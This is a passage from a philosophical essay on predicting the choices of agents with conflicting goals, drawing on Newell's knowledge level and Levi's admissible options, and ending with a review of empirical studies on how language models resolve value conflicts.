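Stockton's story fits both accounts. The princess may have committed herself to one outcome during her sleepless nights, or she may have picked a door in exhaustion and then stuck to it. Either would explain why she signals without hesitating.

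### Adding facts about processing

Outsiders rarely know an agent's rules in as much detail as a Soar programmer does. Newell thought that in practice they use mixed models, which combine a description of knowledge and goals with a few rough facts about processing. He admitted that mixed models are untidy and don't always work, but thought they were often better than pure ones.

His examples, such as forgetting and stress, all concern limited processing, where the added fact corrects a definite prediction. The Soar manual similarly uses "psychology" to mean the way Soar falls short of the knowledge level. When a conflict between goals is unresolved, there is no prediction to correct, so different facts matter because they have to supply the prediction.

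One factor is the order in which options come to mind. It determines the choice of an agent that stops at the first option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. If the traveller is content with any option that achieves two of her three goals, she will take the taxi or the bicycle, whichever she thinks of first. Something similar can happen in Soar, where a program may break a tie after evaluating only some of the tied actions. What comes to mind first is partly predictable. Laird describes how Soar's memory for facts favours items that the program has used recently or often, and items linked to whatever it is dealing with now. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how the speed of recall in ACT-R, another long-established architecture, also depends on how active a memory is. So if the traveller has just been talking to a taxi driver, we should expect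 her to take the taxi.

Knowing what will happen if she does nothing also helps predict her choice. If she booked a taxi last night, it will arrive at half past eight, and she will have to act to avoid taking it. Someone who changes course only for a clear improvement, like the committee with vetoes, will take it.

An agent with only a few seconds to choose may fall back on the first option it thought of, or on chance, while one with plenty of time may deliberate until one of the options has gone. If it is half past eight and the traveller has never been known to decide in under a quarter of an hour, we can predict that she will take the taxi, because after 8.41 she will be too late to cycle. More time to think brings the chess novice's behaviour closer to what the knowledge-level description predicts, but the traveller may spend it deliberating until she can no longer cycle.

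How she resolved the conflict before is often the easiest fact to learn, since we may have seen what she did on the last wet morning. It helps us predict her choice only if something carries over, such as a habit, a commitment or a rule like the ones Soar learns. If she tossed a coin last time and remembers the result but doesn't care about it, we have learned nothing about what she will do today.

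Newell described another kind of mixture, in which we treat the parts of a system as small agents with their own knowledge and goals. We could divide the traveller into one part that wants to stay dry and another that wants to post the parcel. Each part is easy to predict because it has a single goal. The difficulty is now in predicting how the two combine, which requires knowing something about the mechanism that connects them. Newell accepted such descriptions provided that symbol-level descriptions eventually replace them in an actual system.

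The facts in a mixed model can also favour different choices. Suppose the traveller has a taxi booked, cycled on the last wet morning, and has just been looking at her parcel. To predict what she will do, we would have to know how much each of these affects her, and we can't work that out from her goals either.

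## How much can be predicted from goals that conflict

Even if we can't tell which option those facts will lead the traveller to choose, we can predict a good deal about her morning. Unless she dithers until the train has gone, she will take the taxi or the bicycle, because walking achieves only one of her three goals. A friend waiting on the platform can expect her to arrive in time for the train, either wet or still carrying the parcel.

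An observer who can't predict exactly which action an agent will take can often narrow the possibilities to a short list like this one. Newell's rules don't reliably produce such a list, since they select no action for the traveller when read literally. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of choice that produces one for agents who haven't settled how much each of their values counts.

### Levi's admissible options

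In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argues that a rational agent does not always have a single ranking of its values. He says that agents often have to act before they have balanced one value against another, and that to be rational, what they do only has to be admissible, even if it is not best.

Levi begins with value commitments, which limit how an agent may evaluate its options. They include moral principles, professional duties, political loyalties, economic interests and artistic ideals. Few commitments allow only one ranking. In the chapter *Value Structures* (1986), Jones has borrowed money from Smith and can repay her in cash, repay her by cheque or not repay her. If he accepts that he should pay his debts, he has to rank both cash and cheque above not paying. But this commitment doesn't settle whether cash is better than cheque, worse or equally good.

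Jones may therefore evaluate his options in more than one way. In another chapter, *Choice and Foreknowledge*, Levi calls an option admissible if it is best under at least one permissible way of evaluating the options, and he holds that a rational agent should choose only admissible ones. Some of Jones's permissible rankings put paying in cash first and others put paying by cheque first, but none puts not paying first. An observer who knows about this one commitment can tell Smith that she will be paid, but not whether she will be paid in cash or by cheque.

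Levi applies the test only to options that the agent recognises as available. If the observer knows of a bank transfer that Jones has never heard of, the transfer is not one of the options tested, however convenient it would be.

### Two predictions from the same scores

Observers can also make a list by excluding only dominated options, those to which the agent prefers some available alternative. Levi's test often gives a shorter one. Suppose the donor has four new gifts to choose from. As before, the first score is for the arts and the second is for homeless people:

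A = (10, 0)

B = (0, 10)

C = (4, 4)

D = (3, 3)

A goes to an arts charity and B to a shelter. C and D go to two theatre groups that work with homeless people. This time, any weight on the arts from 0 to 1 is permissible.

C serves both goals better than D, so D is dominated. None of the other three is dominated, because each does better than the others on at least one goal or under some weighting of the goals. The first prediction is therefore that she will give A, B or C.

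For Levi's test, call the weight on the arts w, so that the weight on the homeless is 1 − w. The gifts are then worth

A: 10w

B: 10(1 − w)

C: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

C is at least as good as A only if w is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as B only if w is 0.6 or more. No weight meets both conditions, so C is never best. A is best when w is above 0.5 and B when it is below. The second prediction is that she will give A or B.

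Now suppose the first theatre group improves its work, and C scores (6, 6). C is then at least as good as A at weights up to 0.6, and at least as good as B at weights from 0.4 upwards. It is therefore best at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is now admissible.

| Weight on the arts | A | B | C at (4, 4) | C at (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

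The change happens at (5, 5), where C ties with A and B if the two goals are weighted equally. Excluding dominated options leaves the same list before and after the improvement, because that rule does not depend on how far C falls short of A and B.

One reason to rule out the only gift of the three that helps both causes is that the donor could instead toss a coin between A and B. On average she would then achieve (5, 5), which is better for both goals than (4, 4). But someone who gives only one box may care more about what that box does than about averages.

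The calculation also assumes that twice the score is twice as valuable to her. Suppose instead that the value of a score is its square root, so each extra point matters less than the one before. At equal weights, A is then worth ½ × √10, or about 1.6, while C at (4, 4) is worth 2, so C is admissible. If an observer measures the gifts in pounds or hours of work, and the donor doesn't value them in proportion to those amounts, Levi's test may exclude a gift that she would happily give.

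### Choices that pairwise comparisons miss

C, at (4, 4), is admissible when only one of A and B is available, but not when both are. If the arts charity closed, leaving only B and C, C would be best at any weight above 0.6. If the shelter closed instead, C would be best at any weight below 0.4. Levi emphasises in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that we can't always evaluate a choice by comparing options two at a time.

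A donor who follows Levi's rule may give C when the only alternative is A or when it is B, but never when both are available. A donor who gives any undominated gift might choose C in all three cases, so an observer who sees a donor give C when both A and B are available can conclude that she isn't following Levi's rule.

Levi's donor breaks even the weakened axiom that Eliaz and Ok proposed for people with incomplete preferences. She is willing to choose C when the only alternative is A, and when it is B, so the axiom requires her to be willing to choose C when both are available, but she isn't. An experimenter who relied on the axiom would conclude that no ranking, complete or incomplete, could explain her choices. But she has a range of rankings, and is willing to choose any option that is best on at least one of them.

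### A second criterion

When several options are admissible, Levi lets the agent choose among them by a further criterion, such as security, which favours the option whose worst case is least bad.

The traveller's choice between a taxi and a bicycle is an example. The taxi gets her there on time, or 60 minutes late if there is a traffic jam, and the bicycle always gets her there 20 minutes late. If the chance of a jam is p, her expected delay by taxi is 60p minutes, which is less than 20 if p is below one in three. Earlier she put the chance at one in four, but suppose she now thinks any figure from one in five to one in two is reasonable and has no grounds for choosing one.

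Levi's test extends to such cases. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* explains that an option passes if it has the highest expected utility for at least one pairing of a permissible probability with a permissible utility function. The taxi passes because p might be 0.2, and the bicycle passes because p might be 0.5. If the traveller then turns to security, which means comparing the options' worst cases, she cycles, because being 20 minutes late is better than being 60 minutes late. But if the permissible values of p run only from 0.2 to 0.3, only the taxi passes, so she takes it even though its worst case is still an hour's delay.

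The second criterion, security, applies only to options that passed the first test. C at (4, 4) is worth 4 at any weight, whereas A and B are each worth nothing at their least favourable weight, so a donor who put security first would choose C. A donor who follows Levi has already excluded C, and security doesn't separate A from B. If C scores (6, 6) instead, it passes the first test and does best on the second, so an observer who knew both criteria could predict this donor's gift exactly.

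An observer can't tell which criteria an agent will use just from knowing that the agent is rational. Levi's theory is about how agents ought to choose, and it has rivals. *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no theory of hard choices, such as the choice between law school and a doctorate in philosophy, can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints. It sorts existing theories by the constraints they violate. A reasonable person could follow any of several theories, so the observer has to find out which one the agent follows.

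### What a list of options tells us

A list is a real prediction if it can turn out wrong. If the donor gives D, both observers are wrong, and if she gives C at (4, 4), the observer who used Levi's test is wrong. The staff of that theatre group can also use his prediction, because they learn from it not to expect the box.

How useful a list is also depends on what the options on it have in common. The taxi and the bicycle both get the traveller to the station, so the friend on the platform can expect her without knowing which she will take. Smith gets her money by either method. The princess's two options have almost nothing in common. Her lover will be either dead or married by the evening, but we already knew that from what is behind the doors, and her goals hardly narrow it down.

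Levi's list doesn't include probabilities. If the donor gives away 100 boxes and tosses a fair coin between A and B each time, the arts charity will get between 40 and 60 of them with a probability of about 96 per cent. The total would be quite predictable even though individual gifts would not. That forecast depends on knowing that she uses the coin, because each gift would be just as admissible if she sent all 100 boxes to the shelter.

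### Three ways to shorten the list

An observer who wants a more exact prediction can ask the agent about its priorities, look at its past trade-offs or find out how it makes decisions. Each of these works only for some choices.

Suppose the donor says that the arts matter more to her than homelessness. If she means that the arts get more than half the weight, we can predict that she will give A when C scores (4, 4). When C scores (6, 6), we can predict only that she will give A or C, because C is best if the arts get a weight between 0.5 and 0.6, and A is best above that. If she means instead that the arts always come first, we can predict A in both cases. But then she would have to give up any amount of help for homeless people for the smallest gain to the arts, and few people who say such things mean that.

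Written priorities may also fail to cover the conflict that comes up. One policy in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of language models, contains ten principles and twelve priority rules. The principles form 45 pairs, so if each rule ranks a different pair, 33 pairs have no rule of their own, although an observer may be able to rank some of them by combining rules. Some agents also won't state their priorities honestly. The princess had good reason to hide hers, because she was sitting beside the king who had put her lover on trial.

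Past trade-offs can be more exact. Suppose the donor once gave a box that scored (5, 0) when she could have given (0, 4), and on another occasion gave (0, 6) when she could have given (5, 0). If she has a single fixed weight, the first choice shows that

5w ≥ 4(1 − w), so w is at least 4/9, or about 0.44.

The second shows that

6(1 − w) ≥ 5w, so w is at most 6/11, or about 0.55.

For any weight in this range, C at (6, 6) is better than A and B, so we can predict that she will choose C. If C scores only (4, 4), the same record leaves both A and B possible, because her weight could be above or below 0.5.

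But these inequalities assume that she has a single weight. If she has a range of permissible weights, choosing (5, 0) over (0, 4) shows only that some weight in the range favours the arts gift. Next week she could choose (0, 4) over (5, 0) without having changed her mind. An observer who treats every choice as evidence of one fixed weight will expect too much consistency from her. Repeated choices in similar circumstances help to show whether she has a single weight or a range.

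Of the three kinds of facts, only those about how she decides help when she has no priority to state and no trade-off to reveal. If she always gives the suitable box nearest the door, and that box is A, we can predict that she will give A. That prediction fails if someone moves another suitable box nearer the door. If she tosses a coin, we can know her method completely and still have only an even chance of predicting a single gift.

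### Newell's case for accepting the gap

Newell accepted that such predictions would be incomplete because the observer usually has only information from outside the agent. He described the knowledge level as an attempt to build the best possible model of an agent's behaviour from that information, and concluded that if an incomplete description is the best anyone can manage, "it must be tolerated".

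This is a good argument, but it holds only if the description is the best available. An observer can often learn an agent's goals, priorities and trade-offs by watching it and asking it. A description that lists the donor's goals but omits the weights she has revealed for years is worse than it needs to be. We have to accept only the gap that remains after such inquiry.

That gap covers nearly everything we want to know about the princess, because she tells no one and chooses only once. Newell thought that a symbol-level description of her could predict her choice better, but nobody in the arena had one, including the lover, who had to open a door knowing only what could be observed of her from outside.

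An observer of a computer program may be in a better position, because they may be able to run a copy and see what it does. They then have no reason to accept a vague prediction, unless a quick answer matters more than an exact one.

### Language models with conflicting instructions

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are an interesting case because observers can ask them the same question thousands of times. Developers also publish some of the principles they want their models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts help that could be dangerous. These principles conflict when a user asks for information that a researcher might need and a criminal might misuse.

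In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such clashes. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that forced a trade-off between the values in each pair. In one request, a user wants a punchy paragraph assuring the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered, and an AI judge scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models differed sharply on over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests.

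Models from different companies may simply have different principles, so the five OpenAI models, which share one spec, are a better test. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,000 requests on which those five disagreed strongly, and had three AI judges compare the answers with the spec. For 18 per cent of the requests, a majority of the judges passed every answer. The principles permitted several different replies, much as the traveller's goals permit the taxi and the bicycle. For another 5 per cent, none of the five answers passed, in some cases because the principles contradicted one another. (Any two judges agreed only about seven times in ten, so the exact shares depend on who reads the spec.)

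In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) prompted five small and medium-sized models to take on two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller, and gave neither role priority. They used eight pairs of roles and 20 tasks for each pair, with 10 leaning towards each role. The models took one side in 45 per cent of their answers, compromised in 30 per cent, answered separately for each role in 23 per cent and refused in 2 per cent. They mentioned a conflict 96 per cent of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but in only half of their answers to the ordinary tasks.

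The instructions didn't determine these answers, but the answers followed patterns. When the models took sides between buyer and seller, they favoured the buyer by 34 percentage points. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models tended to stress ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patterns may come from the text the models learned from or from later training. The patterns could still be unstated priorities, since people get many of their priorities from their upbringing.

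An agent that ranks one goal above another should do so however the question is phrased, so a pattern that changes with wording would be evidence against such a ranking. Lee and colleagues found that changing how the prompt combined the two roles altered the mix of strategies nearly nine times as much as ordinary rephrasing did. Whether a model compromised or took a side therefore depended partly on the prompt. Its lean towards the buyer may depend less on it, since a model can change the form of its answer and still favour the same side.

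Other research has found much more order. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, and a utility function predicted most of their choices. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't reveal a gap in their preferences by declining to choose, as some human subjects did. The paper treats confident, consistent answers as a sign of completeness, though a program that settled every conflict alphabetically would give such answers too. When the models could answer questions in their own words, even the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

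Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, retested this result by making outcomes slightly better or worse. They arranged 100 sets of seven versions from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A model with a consistent ranking should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. On average, 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed, and for the best model, 80.1 per cent did. The test is strict, since one small dip makes a whole sequence fail, and the models did mostly respond to improvements in the right direction. When they chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. An observer could therefore predict that choice very well, but couldn't rely on a model to choose a slightly improved outcome over something else at least as often as it chose the original.

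A model might also switch between several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models compare jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people a driverless car might have to sacrifice. In nearly all cases, no single ranking with random errors could explain a model's choices, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. This resembles Levi's picture of an agent with several permissible evaluations. But several rankings were needed to explain some models' choices even for city populations, where there is a right answer. One model placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Several rankings can therefore come from confusion as well as from conflicting values.

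A ranking that predicts an agent's choices well may not predict its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices, and these predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for the outcome the model ranked higher only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The rankings therefore did not predict how hard the models would work for an outcome.
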